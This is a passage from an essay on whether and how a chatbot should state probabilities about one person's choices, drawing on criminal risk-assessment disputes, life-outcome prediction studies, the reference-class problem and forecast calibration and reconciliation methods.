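Changing *n* also can't turn an estimate about a group into an estimate about Jones. Suppose 60% of a large group will reoffend. Every member may have a 60% risk, or 60% of them may be certain to reoffend while the other 40% never will. In either case, if we pick two members at random, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. As long as we see only one outcome per person, we can't tell which kind of group we have, however much data we collect. Imrey and Dawid conclude that an interval for Jones's own risk, as distinct from his group's, cannot exist without data on Jones.

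Repeated outcomes for one person would change this. Doctors can estimate a patient's own risk of migraine from the weeks in which she did and didn't have one. If the user's manager has ruled on ten requests like hers and granted seven, Wilson's formula gives a valid but discouragingly wide interval for his own rate of agreement, 40% to 89%. This assumes that the ten decisions were independent, and Imrey and Dawid warn that events close together in time tend to resemble each other.

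### What the authors answered

Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, admitted "some of the charges". They said they had no better method because the tests' developers had not used statistical models that allow one. They also argued that this made no difference, because anyone who rejects their wide margins must accept that the margins for individuals are unknown or incalculable, which they considered just as unacceptable in a professional tool.

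Their later attempts used logistic regression, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities. A 2010 study used a formula meant for outcomes that can take any numerical value, which is unjustified when the outcome is yes or no. In 2013, Hart and Cooke fitted a model to 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom had reoffended, and calculated an interval for each man's estimated risk. *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) quotes their finding that the intervals overlapped completely within the low-risk and high-risk groups, and almost completely between them. Hart and Cooke concluded that such tests cannot estimate one person's probability with any reasonable precision.

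These intervals were at least real ones, but Imrey and Dawid show that they describe everybody with a given score. They were wide because 16 reoffenders are very little data for a model with four variables, and more data would narrow them. The original group intervals can narrow even without new data. When Imrey and Dawid used the fact that risk rises steadily from one VRAG category to the next, the interval for category 5 went from 27–44% to 27–35%.

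### Deciding with a group's rate

The two sides also disagreed about what a percentage is for. Hart and his colleagues wanted to know how confidently a test can predict what Jones will do, while their critics asked what a court should do about him, given that nobody can be sure.

Mossman used the VRAG's figures in a story about two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether each penny drawn comes from the Denver mint. The jars' records match the nine VRAG categories. Jar 4 has produced 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws and jar 8 has produced 22 in 29, so a ticket that pays a dollar for a Denver penny is worth about 17 cents for jar 4 and about 75 cents for jar 8. By the method of Hart and his colleagues, the individual intervals are 1% to 86% for jar 4 and 12% to 99% for jar 8. A sister who relied on these intervals might charge almost the same for both tickets, and she would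 lose a lot of money.

Even uncertainty about a group's rate often leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose the user would ask for a four-day week if her chance of success were above 40%. If the evidence supports a range of 55% to 85%, she should ask. If it supports a range of 30% to 60%, either choice might be a mistake, but Mossman and Sellke note that it is still sensible to decide by whether the best estimate is above or below the threshold.

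Someone still has to make the decision, even without a number. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped to develop the VRAG, asked in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (2008) what a clinician should do about the release of a violent patient if not consult the best available evidence. They cited more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related test, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries. They argued that giving up the tests would make decisions less accurate and so cause avoidable harm to victims, needless confinement of offenders, or both.

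Hart and his colleagues replied that formulas had beaten clinicians in slightly less than half of the comparisons, and that nobody should bet heavily on a coin toss. This is a poor answer because most of the other comparisons were ties.

### What survives

The card game shows that a probability can be exact while the outcome remains uncertain. The player knows his exact chance of winning and still loses one deal in four. Conversely, a user might be nearly sure that her manager will approve a day's leave without knowing whether the chance is 95% or 99.9%.

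A 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues reported that even experts confuse uncertainty about an estimate with variability in outcomes, and called the result an "illusion of predictability". Hart and his colleagues made the opposite mistake by treating an unpredictable outcome as though it made the probability imprecise. A user who reads "73%" is probably more at risk of the illusion than of Hart's mistake. The figure leaves a 27% chance that her manager will refuse, but its precision makes him seem predictable.

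The fallback argument, that the margin of error is unknown or incalculable, was weak against the VRAG. Each VRAG percentage is based on a known number of people, so anyone can calculate how far the group's rate might be off. A chatbot's 73% isn't based on such a group, so nobody can say what *n* should be, and Wilson's formula can't give an interval.

This also limits how much the replies help a chatbot's defenders. Mossman and Sellke defended "well-grounded" probabilistic predictions about single events, and the 75% in the card game is as well grounded as a probability can be. The user doesn't know whether the model's 73% is grounded in anything. An unknown margin of error doesn't make the number useless, since a developer could still test the model's calibration. But until someone does, the complaint that Hart and his colleagues made about the tests applies to the chatbot too.

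### Six outcomes and 160 teams

Researchers have mostly done badly at predicting what will happen to individual people, despite trying hard and having far more data than any chatbot user could type in. This is a better argument against confident percentages than one that depends on confidence intervals.

The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables covering birth to age nine, along with the outcomes at age 15 for 2,121 of the families. Contestants had to predict the outcomes for the others.

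The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", material hardship in the household, eviction, whether the child's caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Of the 457 researchers who applied, many worked in teams, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that their methods ranged from conventional statistics to various kinds of machine learning.

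The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen, using the measure

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean squared error is the Brier score. The imaginary model that made forecasts about ten managers had a Brier score of 0.21, while predicting the base rate for every manager would score 0.24, so the model's R² is 1 − 0.21/0.24, or about 0.13.

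The best R² in the Challenge was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and only about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, who won for three of the six outcomes, reported in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (2019) that their predictions were at most 20% better than predicting the average.

The organisers also compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The winning entries did only modestly better, so thousands of further facts about each family had improved the predictions very little.

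*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores for different outcomes aren't strictly comparable because the base rates differed. About 21% of caregivers had lost a job, but only 6% of families had faced eviction. Always forecasting 6% for eviction gives a Brier score of 0.056, and a model with an R² of 0.05 scores about 0.054.

### Why the best predictions were poor

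*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three explanations that researchers have proposed. Scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning.

To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the winning model predicted. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

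Total error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the difference between the prediction and the true average for those people. A better method can reduce only the learning error. To reduce the variation among people who look identical, researchers have to know more about each person or ask an easier question.

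Some of the irreducible error came from events after the data ended. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. Charles took his online classes in the basement for one term and spent much of that time playing video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement, but the survey had already recorded the bad term.

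Other relevant facts could have been collected, but the survey had no questions about them. Lola, who did much better than predicted, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning. The survey did have a question about how close Hennessey felt to her mother, and she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the model could not distinguish her from a teenager with an ordinary strained relationship. It predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

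Learning error was hard to avoid because the data covered few families relative to the number of variables. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, and a model included only the effects of single variables and pairs, it would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 cases.

More people would help with that, but a larger dataset doesn't always give better predictions. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large set of government records, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Similarly, the user might learn more from one remark her manager has made about part-time work than from a long account of his character.

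Cantrell and colleagues also checked whether the Challenge had simply picked six difficult outcomes. They returned to the same families, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model was no better than predicting the average. The median improvement in R² over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

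A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's caregiver was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These things tend to persist, so earlier measurements are a good guide to later ones. Outcomes about parents were more predictable than outcomes about teenagers, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02. Scales that combine several answers were more predictable than single items, with a median of 0.06 compared with 0.02, presumably because some of the chance variation in the answers cancels out. A manager's reply to one request is a single event, so its chance variation can't cancel out in this way.

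The comparison with managers has limits. The families' outcomes were six years away, while the user may have her answer next week, and far less can happen to her manager in that time. Lundberg and colleagues expect very short horizons, such as a single day, to be an exception to the general pattern. The user can also ask someone outright, which the models could not do. But a shorter wait only rules out events that would have come later. The forecast still lacks whatever nobody mentioned, and "he dislikes surprises" is at least as crude a measurement as "not very close".

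### How far from the base rate a forecast should go

Low predictability limits how widely good forecasts can spread. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, their Brier score is the uncertainty from the base rate minus the variance of the forecasts. For a base rate *b*, it follows that

R² = variance of the forecasts / (b × (1 − b))

Suppose again that 60% of managers agree to such requests. For several levels of R², the table shows the standard deviation of calibrated forecasts, which is roughly how far a typical forecast lies from 60%.

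| R² | Where this level occurred | Typical distance from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Median of the 484 outcomes | 8 points |
| 0.05 | Four of the six Challenge outcomes | 11 points |
| 0.20 | Grades and material hardship | 22 points |
| 0.63 | Caregiver's marriage | 39 points |

If managers' decisions are about as predictable as evictions were, most good forecasts will fall between 49% and 71%. A forecast of 73% would be slightly outside that range, and 90% should be rare. If a chatbot regularly tells users, based on a few paragraphs, that their managers are 90% likely to agree, its forecasts imply that it can predict people far better than the Challenge's winners could.

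This argument counts against percentages far from the base rate, but it doesn't show that the model should give no percentage at all. A user who had expected a refusal would learn something even from the base rate.

The objection to giving any number is strongest when nobody knows the base rate. The VRAG's developers counted what happened to 618 people, while the 60% in this example is made up. For most questions people ask about a partner, a friend or a boss, no one has kept count, so a cautious model that tries to stay near the base rate has to guess that rate too.

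## The case for a percentage that shows how much evidence is behind it

A model that has to guess the base rate can still give its best estimate, as long as it also tells the user how shaky that estimate is. Supporters of this third view think "70%" is more useful than "probably", but that the user also needs to know how much evidence is behind the number.

### Resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis argues that people should give their actual estimate and then explain how unsure they are, rather than round it or make it vague so that nobody takes it too seriously. By this argument, someone who thinks, off the top of her head, that there is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year should say "12%" and explain her uncertainty, rather than say "10%" or "pretty unlikely".

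Rounding suggests that an estimate is uncertain but doesn't show how uncertain. "10%" might mean exactly 10%, and someone who hears "roughly 1,000" can't tell whether the speaker is unsure of the last three digits or the first. Rounding also discards the better estimate. If a forecaster puts the risk of a famine at 12% but reports 10%, a listener who multiplies that figure by other guesses to work out what prevention is worth will get a result a sixth too low.

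Lewis adds that rounding percentages to the nearest ten loses half the information. This is technically true, because it takes about 6.6 yes-or-no questions to pick out one of 100 values and 3.3 to pick out one of ten. But commenters on a forum copy of *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* objected that the remaining half is worth far more, and Lewis agreed. As calculated earlier, an ideal forecaster loses almost no accuracy by rounding to ten categories.

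Lewis's better argument is that rounding loses a little accuracy and gains none in return. Someone torn between 10% and 15% who leans towards 10% might say 12%, and rounding that to 10% discards the leaning. Even if the second digit of a chatbot's "73%" is mostly noise, rounding will usually just add another small error. The problem with "73%" is what readers infer from it, and Lewis would address that by stating the estimate's resilience.

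A probability's resilience is how little a given piece of new evidence would move it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about it in 1977. Lewis compares two guesses of 50%, one that a coin will land heads and one that it is before noon in a place he has never heard of. A few seconds online would move the second guess to nearly 0% or 100% but would barely change the first.

He suggests two ways to express this. One is a margin of error, which works best for something people can eventually measure, such as Alice's height. The other is the change he would expect if he knew more, as in "12%, but another five hours of work would probably move it by 6 points". The second suits forecasts about a manager better, because the manager will say yes or no and nobody will ever observe the "true" chance of a yes.

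### Ten cases or a thousand

Imagine two models that both give the manager a 70% chance of agreeing to a four-day week. The first has evidence worth seven agreements and three refusals in comparable cases, and the second has evidence worth 700 and 300. Statisticians can describe both with a Beta distribution, which gives each possible rate of agreement *p* a weight proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

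Here *a* is the number of agreements and *b* is the number of refusals. The chance that the next manager agrees is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When another case comes in, the forecaster adds one to *a* or *b* and recalculates.

| | 7 agreements, 3 refusals | 700 agreements, 300 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 70% | 70% |
| 90% interval for the rate | 45% to 90% | 68% to 72% |
| Estimate after one more refusal | 63.6% | 69.93% |
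| Estimate after one more agreement | 72.7% | 70.03% |
| Average size of the change | 3.8 points | 0.04 points |

In the first column there is a 30% chance that the estimate falls by 6.4 points and a 70% chance that it rises by 2.7, so the expected change is zero. It has to be zero because a forecaster who expects the next piece of evidence to raise her estimate on average should have raised it already. She can still think a rise is more likely than a fall, as she would here, because the fall would be bigger.

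A developer could use this to test a chatbot without waiting for any manager to decide. The developer would give it half of each description, record its estimate and how much it expected that estimate to change, and then supply the other half. If the estimates clearly rose on average across many descriptions, the early ones were too low. If they typically moved by 15 points when the chatbot had predicted 5, it had overstated their resilience. However, a chatbot that ignored the new information would look perfectly resilient on this test.

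The Beta calculation also depends on what the cases are. If the thousand cases are decisions by managers in general, one more such decision will hardly change the estimate, but one fact about this manager might. If he said last week that he would never again approve part-time hours, the 70% should drop sharply, however many other managers' decisions it is based on. So a model that calls its estimate "firm" should also say what kind of new evidence would hardly change it.

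One comment on the essay lists several kinds of evidence a forecaster could have in mind, including what they will learn anyway, what they would work out by thinking harder, and what a top forecaster would conclude in their place. The relevant evidence for the user is probably what she could find out before asking for the four-day week.

### What a range can mean

If a chatbot answers "between 55% and 85%", the range might describe the spread of an estimate, as in the Beta example. In that case, some rates of agreement in the range are more plausible than others, the best estimate is somewhere near the middle, and more cases would narrow the range.

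A forecast might instead show how far different methods disagree. *How to tame uncertainty* (Freiberger, 2018) shows temperature projections from climate centres around the world. All of them predict significant warming this century, but they differ because the centres' models make different assumptions, for example about carbon dioxide. Similarly, a chatbot might reach 55% by considering managers in general and 85% by considering how relaxed a particular manager is about working from home. More cases of either kind wouldn't close that gap, because the disagreement is over which comparison to trust.

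Close agreement between methods is little reassurance if they all make the same mistake. In *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, Nguyen (2024) warns against presenting the raw output of epidemic models as direct projections when policy depends on the results.

Some philosophers would read the range as a set of permissible beliefs. On this reading, the evidence rules out 40% and 95% but gives no reason to prefer the midpoint, 70%, to 60% or 80%.

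These readings can lead to different advice. Suppose the user should ask only if her chance of success is above 65%. If the range is the spread of an estimate centred on 70%, she should ask. If it is a set of permissible beliefs, some are above 65% and some below, so the evidence doesn't determine whether she should ask. If it reflects a disagreement between two methods, she needs to work out which method suits her manager. A chatbot that writes only "55% to 85%" leaves her to guess which it means.

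### Does the range matter for one decision?

The main objection to the third view is that a person making a single decision needs only the central estimate. Suppose the user values a yes at $3,500 and thinks that a refusal would cost her $6,500 in goodwill. Asking then breaks even at a 65% chance of success, and at 70% it is worth

0.7 × $3,500 − 0.3 × $6,500 = $500

on average. The range makes no difference to this figure. The value of asking rises in a straight line with the probability, so averaging over all the rates in either Beta distribution gives the same $500. With ten cases or a thousand, she should ask.

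This is correct if she has to decide today, and Lewis accepts that someone who can't learn any more should act on her best estimate. But she can often learn more. Suppose a colleague made a similar request last year, and she could ask over lunch how it went.

If her estimate rests on evidence equivalent to ten cases, hearing of a refusal would lower it to 64%, below the break-even point, so she would drop the idea. Hearing of an agreement would raise it to 73% and make asking worth about $773. She has a 70% chance of hearing of an agreement, so her expected gain with the lunch is 0.7 × $773, or about $541. Without the lunch it is $500, so the lunch is worth $41. Learning the true rate of agreement would be worth about $360.

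When the evidence is equivalent to a thousand cases, the lunch can't change the decision, because neither answer could push the estimate below 65%. Both models wrote "70%", but only the first user has a reason to ask around before approaching her manager.

Resilience is useful only when new evidence could plausibly move the estimate past the point where the user would decide differently, and when that evidence is worth the effort of getting it. If she would go ahead at any chance above 40%, then even with the weaker evidence it would take eight more refusals in a row to change her mind.

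Knowing how much evidence is behind the model's estimate also helps her combine it with what she already knows. Suppose she remembers two comparable refusals that she forgot to mention. She should lower the estimate to 58% if it is based on ten cases, but leave it almost unchanged if it is based on a thousand.

The objection also assumes that only one outcome is at stake. Suppose she plans to make two requests, and the manager has a fixed but unknown rate of agreeing. With the weaker evidence, the chance that he grants both is (7 × 8)/(10 × 11), or 51%, because a first yes would be a sign that his rate is high. With the stronger evidence, it is 49%. The gap is small, but the effect matters a lot to a company whose chatbot advises thousands of employees from the same estimate, because any error in the estimate affects all of them at once.

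### Ways to write the answer

A chatbot could show how much evidence it has in several ways.

| Form | Example | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "Between 55% and 85%" | What the range describes, and which value to act on |
| Rounded number | "About 70%" | How rough "about" is |
| Base rate, then adjustment | "Perhaps 60% of managers would agree, and his flexibility raises that to about 70%" | How reliable either step is |
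| What would change it | "About 70%, but nearer 50% if he has refused a colleague" | How likely it is that he has |

A rounded number is often good enough. Lewis himself thinks it would be silly to tell a friend that he'll be back in 13 minutes but might revise that by three minutes either way, when he could say "quarter of an hour-ish". Someone who is just curious about how her manager will behave doesn't need more than "about 70%".

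A base rate followed by an adjustment has a big advantage over a range for someone about to act on the answer, because she can correct it. If she knows that her company has never allowed a four-day week, she can see that the 60% base rate is wrong for her. Or she may know that he allows home working on Fridays only because the office is closed, which makes the adjustment wrong. If she were told only "between 55% and 85%", she couldn't tell how either fact should change the estimate.

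The most direct way to express resilience is to say what would change the estimate, since the user then knows what to find out. An answer that combines these forms might be: "I'd guess about 70%. I think most managers agree to requests like this, though I have no figures, and he sounds flexible. If he has refused a colleague, I'd say 50%, so it's worth finding that out first." This is clumsier than "73%". A reader raised the same worry about Lewis's proposal, and Lewis answered that an important number is worth the trouble. The number is probably that important to a user who is about to risk her manager's goodwill, but not to one who wonders if a friend will enjoy a film.

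The added words don't help if they are as unfounded as the percentage. A chatbot can write a plausible range without a good basis for its width, so someone has to test the stated resilience just as they would the estimate.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, comes close to the third view without requiring any particular form. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also forbids creating false impressions through what a statement implies beyond its literal content. A bare "73%" could break that rule even if it is the model's best guess, because the second digit suggests evidence the model doesn't have.

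The constitution also describes deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as "epistemic cowardice". "It depends on your manager" would qualify if the model had a useful estimate and withheld it to avoid upsetting the user, but not if it had no idea. The honesty section has no rule about percentages, but it allows the model to leave out the odds when someone doesn't want to hear them, as with a patient who wants to talk through a diagnosis without being told how likely a treatment is to work.

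OpenAI's guidance on expressing uncertainty used to be more specific. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) asked them to use ordinary language such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly requested them. A model asked "Will he agree?" should therefore have answered in words, though it could have given a percentage if the user asked for one.

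The same document recommended round numbers and, where appropriate, ranges for uncertain quantities. When a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is a violation.

One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the manager question. A user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks if she will ever forgive him. In the approved answer, the model says that forgiveness is deeply personal and that it can't predict her response, then offers general advice on rebuilding trust. The unacceptable answer is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." OpenAI used this example to rule out white lies, so it doesn't show that an honest "less likely than not" would also be wrong.

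The document also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is hard to apply to forecasts. A well-calibrated model that writes "probably yes" whenever the chance is 70% will give a hedged wrong answer three times in ten, and the ranking doesn't settle whether it should have given no answer instead. The document also offers a more helpful rule of thumb, that models should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. Resilience matters in the same cases.

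OpenAI has since rewritten its Model Spec around five values, one of them honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 29, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and the update retired much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Even so, the 2025 default against percentages shows what OpenAI wanted then and may not reflect its current policy.

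## Whether one person has a single correct probability

Suppose the user's manager has exactly a 64% chance of agreeing to a four-day week. A model that writes "73%" is then off by nine percentage points, and people can argue about how to measure and report such errors. If the manager has no single correct probability of agreeing, there is no figure to compare 73% with. People who want the model to give no percentage could then say that the number is meaningless, however carefully the model arrived at it.

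### Which managers is he like?

The obvious way to find his probability is to count how often managers like him have agreed. The trouble is that he is like many groups of managers. Here are some invented records:

| Group he belongs to | Requests on record | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All managers | 10,000 | 60% |
| Managers who allow home working on Fridays | 2,000 | 75% |
| Managers who have led their team for over five years | 3,000 | 50% |
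| Managers at his company | 40 | 35% |
| Managers at his company with both of those features | 2 | 50% |

A person belongs to many groups, and the rate for each group can be accurate. To get one figure for that person, someone has to choose a group, and the counts don't show which one to prefer. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class, and John Venn had described it in the nineteenth century. In Venn's example, the chance that John Smith, aged 50, will reach 61 depends on which people we compare him with.

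A common suggestion is to use the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. In the table, neither the home-working group nor the long-serving group contains the other, so neither is narrower. Only two managers match every known fact, which is too few for reliable statistics. If we add that he dislikes surprises, the group may contain only him, and we don't have his answer yet.

Richard von Mises defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of similar events, and he called it "total nonsense" to give any value as one individual's risk. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) quotes him as saying that the probability of winning a battle has no place in his theory, just as physicists don't calculate the "work" an actor does in reciting his part.

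### Changing the definition of probability

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency, runs into some version of the reference class problem, in which a person's probability depends on which group they are placed in.

The oldest definition of probability is the share of equally possible cases in which an event happens. This share depends on how we divide the cases. Two coin tosses can be divided into three cases (no heads, one head, two heads) or four (taking the order into account), so the chance of two heads is either a third or a quarter. Another definition is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. This depends on which evidence we include, and "he allows home working" alone supports a different figure from the user's whole description.

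Propensity theorists say that a probability is a physical tendency of a situation, like the tendency of arsenic to kill, so they have to say which features make up the situation. Some include the complete state of the universe, which would single out one value, but nobody could ever know that state. Strict subjectivists need no reference class either, because they take a probability to be just someone's degree of belief. They allow the user to believe 73% or 20% as long as her beliefs are consistent with each other, so their theory doesn't tell her which of the two to believe.

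According to Hubert, Hájek calls accounts of these last two kinds "no-theory theories", because they avoid the problem only by failing to guide anyone's beliefs or actions. Hájek also separates whether there is a right group from how anyone could find it, which is what the user needs to know. He thinks a theory can at best answer the first question.

### Two valid risks for one patient

Medicine has real examples of this. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a 1995 study by Lemeshow and colleagues, who applied two models of the risk of death to 11,320 intensive-care patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their forecasts differed by only one percentage point on average. For individual patients, though, they often disagreed:

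| Gap between the two forecasts | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 19.1% |
| More than 20 points | 19.8% |

One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but they shared only three: coma, a blood test for kidney function, and blood oxygen. In effect, each model put the same patient in a different reference class.

Stern uses six patients to show how such models can be equally good. Three will have a heart attack, say, and three won't. A method sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have heart attacks, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this, because any of the three heart-attack patients could be the one in the low-risk group, and any of the other three could be the one in the high-risk group. All nine methods have the same calibration, discrimination and Brier score (0.22), but no patient is in the same group every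 time.

He recommends saying "the probability of a heart attack *given these risk factors*" and making no claim about the patient's true risk. Better models won't necessarily agree more, because a model with good discrimination spreads patients over a wider range of risks, which leaves more room for large disagreements.

### Dawid's two routes

In *On Individual Risk* (2018), the statistician Philip Dawid, who helped to rebut the margins of error for individual offenders, looked for a definition of individual risk that would withstand these problems. He tried working from groups to individuals, and then from individuals to groups.

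For the first route, he imagines a student called Karl who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his other exams, and 40% of other students fail statistics. Someone who knew only one of these rates could reasonably use it as Karl's risk of failing, but someone who knew both would have to combine them, and there is no simple way to do that. The user has the same choice between her manager's record on all sorts of requests and all managers' record on four-day weeks.

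Even an endless record of Karl's attempts at this exam might not reveal his risk of failing the first one. Suppose each failure damages his confidence and each pass improves it. Dawid compares this to an urn that contains one red ball and one green ball. After each draw, we put the ball back and add another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles at a value that depends on the early draws and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. But the chance of red on the first draw is still 50%. Similarly, a manager who is pleased with how the first four-day week he approved worked out might go on to approve nearly all later requests, so his later record would be a poor measure of how likely he was to approve the first.

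Dawid sees no clear reason why the rate should settle down as we add more facts about a person, and little evidence that it does. The evidence would be hard to gather, since the group of people who match on every fact shrinks until it contains one person.

The second route takes forecasts from any source and tests them on groups. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every evening is right on average, but she fails a test that checks only the odd-numbered days. The strictest version of the test allows any selection based only on information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must converge. So the tests come close to identifying one correct forecast for each case, without anyone assuming that one exists.

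This holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change her figure for one manager, or for a thousand, to anything she liked and still pass in the limit. No procedure is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass however events turn out. Which forecasts pass also depends on the information used to make them. A model given only information about home working might correctly give 75% to each manager in a large group, while a model given more information gives some of them 95% and others 40%. Both could pass, as long as the second model's forecasts for that group average 75%.

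Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, but he doesn't want to give up forecasting. He advises someone assessing a prisoner for parole to consider everything known about the man and state the odds at which she would bet on his committing a violent act. Other people should then judge her by how well her past forecasts matched outcomes. If she has passed a good range of tests, they can have "some limited confidence" in her figure for this prisoner.

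He adds that detailed information makes forecasts harder to keep calibrated, so a forecaster might deliberately use only a few simple facts. This is awkward for a chatbot because every user's description is different. A developer could have the model extract a few facts from each description and base the percentage only on those. The model would miss some unusual facts that should change the forecast, such as a broken leg, but there would be enough similar cases to check its calibration.

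### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a computer science paper, precisely defines what it means to test forecasts without true probabilities. A model passes if no one could tell the real world from one in which the model's probabilities were true.

To run the test on managers, we would take a large set of past requests and make a second version of the records. In the second version, we replace each manager's real answer with a simulated one, which is "yes" with whatever probability the model gave him. A tester then looks at cases from one version or the other and tries to tell which it is. For a chosen set of testers and a small tolerance ε, the model passes if, for every tester,

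|share of real cases the tester flags − share of simulated cases the tester flags| ≤ ε

Suppose finance managers make up 20% of the cases. The model gives them an average probability of 73% of agreeing, but only 48% of them agreed. A tester who flags every finance manager who agreed will flag 0.2 × 48% = 9.6% of the real cases and 0.2 × 73% = 14.6% of the simulated ones. The difference is five percentage points, so the model fails if the tolerance is one point. If finance managers were only 2% of the cases, the difference would be half a point and the model would pass.

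The difficulty of the test depends on how much access the testers have. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The board might see only patients and outcomes, or the program's forecasts as well. It might also be able to request forecasts for invented patients, or to read the program's code. When the board can see the forecasts, passing the test is essentially the same as being calibrated within a large collection of overlapping groups. The audit is stricter when the board can also query the program, and Dwork and colleagues argue that courts that use risk scores should let auditors do this. Anyone can query a chatbot in this way, by changing one detail about a manager and asking again.

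The test, like the reoffending records, can't show whether each person's outcome was already settled. If half of all managers are certain to agree and half are certain to refuse, but no tester can tell which are which, a forecast of 50% for everyone passes. The same forecast would fail if someone later found a way to tell them apart.

### What happens when two forecasters disagree

Stern's intensive-care models leave a doctor with two respectable numbers and no way to choose. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that this needn't last if both sides accept the same data. Their procedure has four steps:

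1. Find all the cases in which the two forecasts differ by more than some tolerance, such as ten points.
2. Split them into those where the first forecaster is higher and those where the second is higher.
3. Compare each forecaster's average in each group with the share of events that happened. The two averages are more than ten points apart, so at least one of them must be more than five points from the truth about that group.
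4. Take the worst error, counting both its size and the size of the group, and shift that forecaster's figures for the whole group by the amount of the error. Then start again, and stop when few disagreements remain.

Imagine that a chatbot and a simple points score have each made forecasts for 1,000 managers. They are within ten points of each other for 600 of them. The others fall into two groups:

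| Managers | Chatbot | Points score | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 73% | 50% | 165 (55%) |
| 100 | 45% | 65% | 60 (60%) |

The chatbot's 18-point error on the 300 managers is the largest, so its forecast for each of them drops from 73% to 55%. This lowers its Brier score by the group's share of the cases times the square of the error, 0.3 × 0.18² = 0.0097. In the next round, its forecasts for the 100 rise from 45% to 60%, which lowers the score by another 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.0023. Now the two forecasters are within five points of each other on all 400. Each correction makes one of them more accurate, and a Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

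The same reasoning applies to the intensive-care study, where the two models differed by more than 20 points on about 2,240 patients. One model must have given the higher probability in at least half of those cases. Across that group of at least 1,100 patients, then, at least one of the models was wrong by ten points or more on average. Its overall calibration did not reveal this error. Stern is right that two valid models can disagree about a patient, but disagreement on this scale shows that at least one of them could be improved.

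If the user's manager is one of the 300, the procedure has not necessarily found his real probability when it arrives at 55%. Roth and colleagues say they guarantee agreement, not truth. Suppose a third forecaster considers whether each company has ever allowed anyone to work four days. Of the 300 managers, 150 are at companies that have, and 120 of them agreed (80%). The other 150 are at companies that haven't, and 45 of them agreed (30%). Both figures are 25 points away from 55%, so the forecasters disagree again, and the manager's probability ends up near 80% or near 30%, depending on his company's history.

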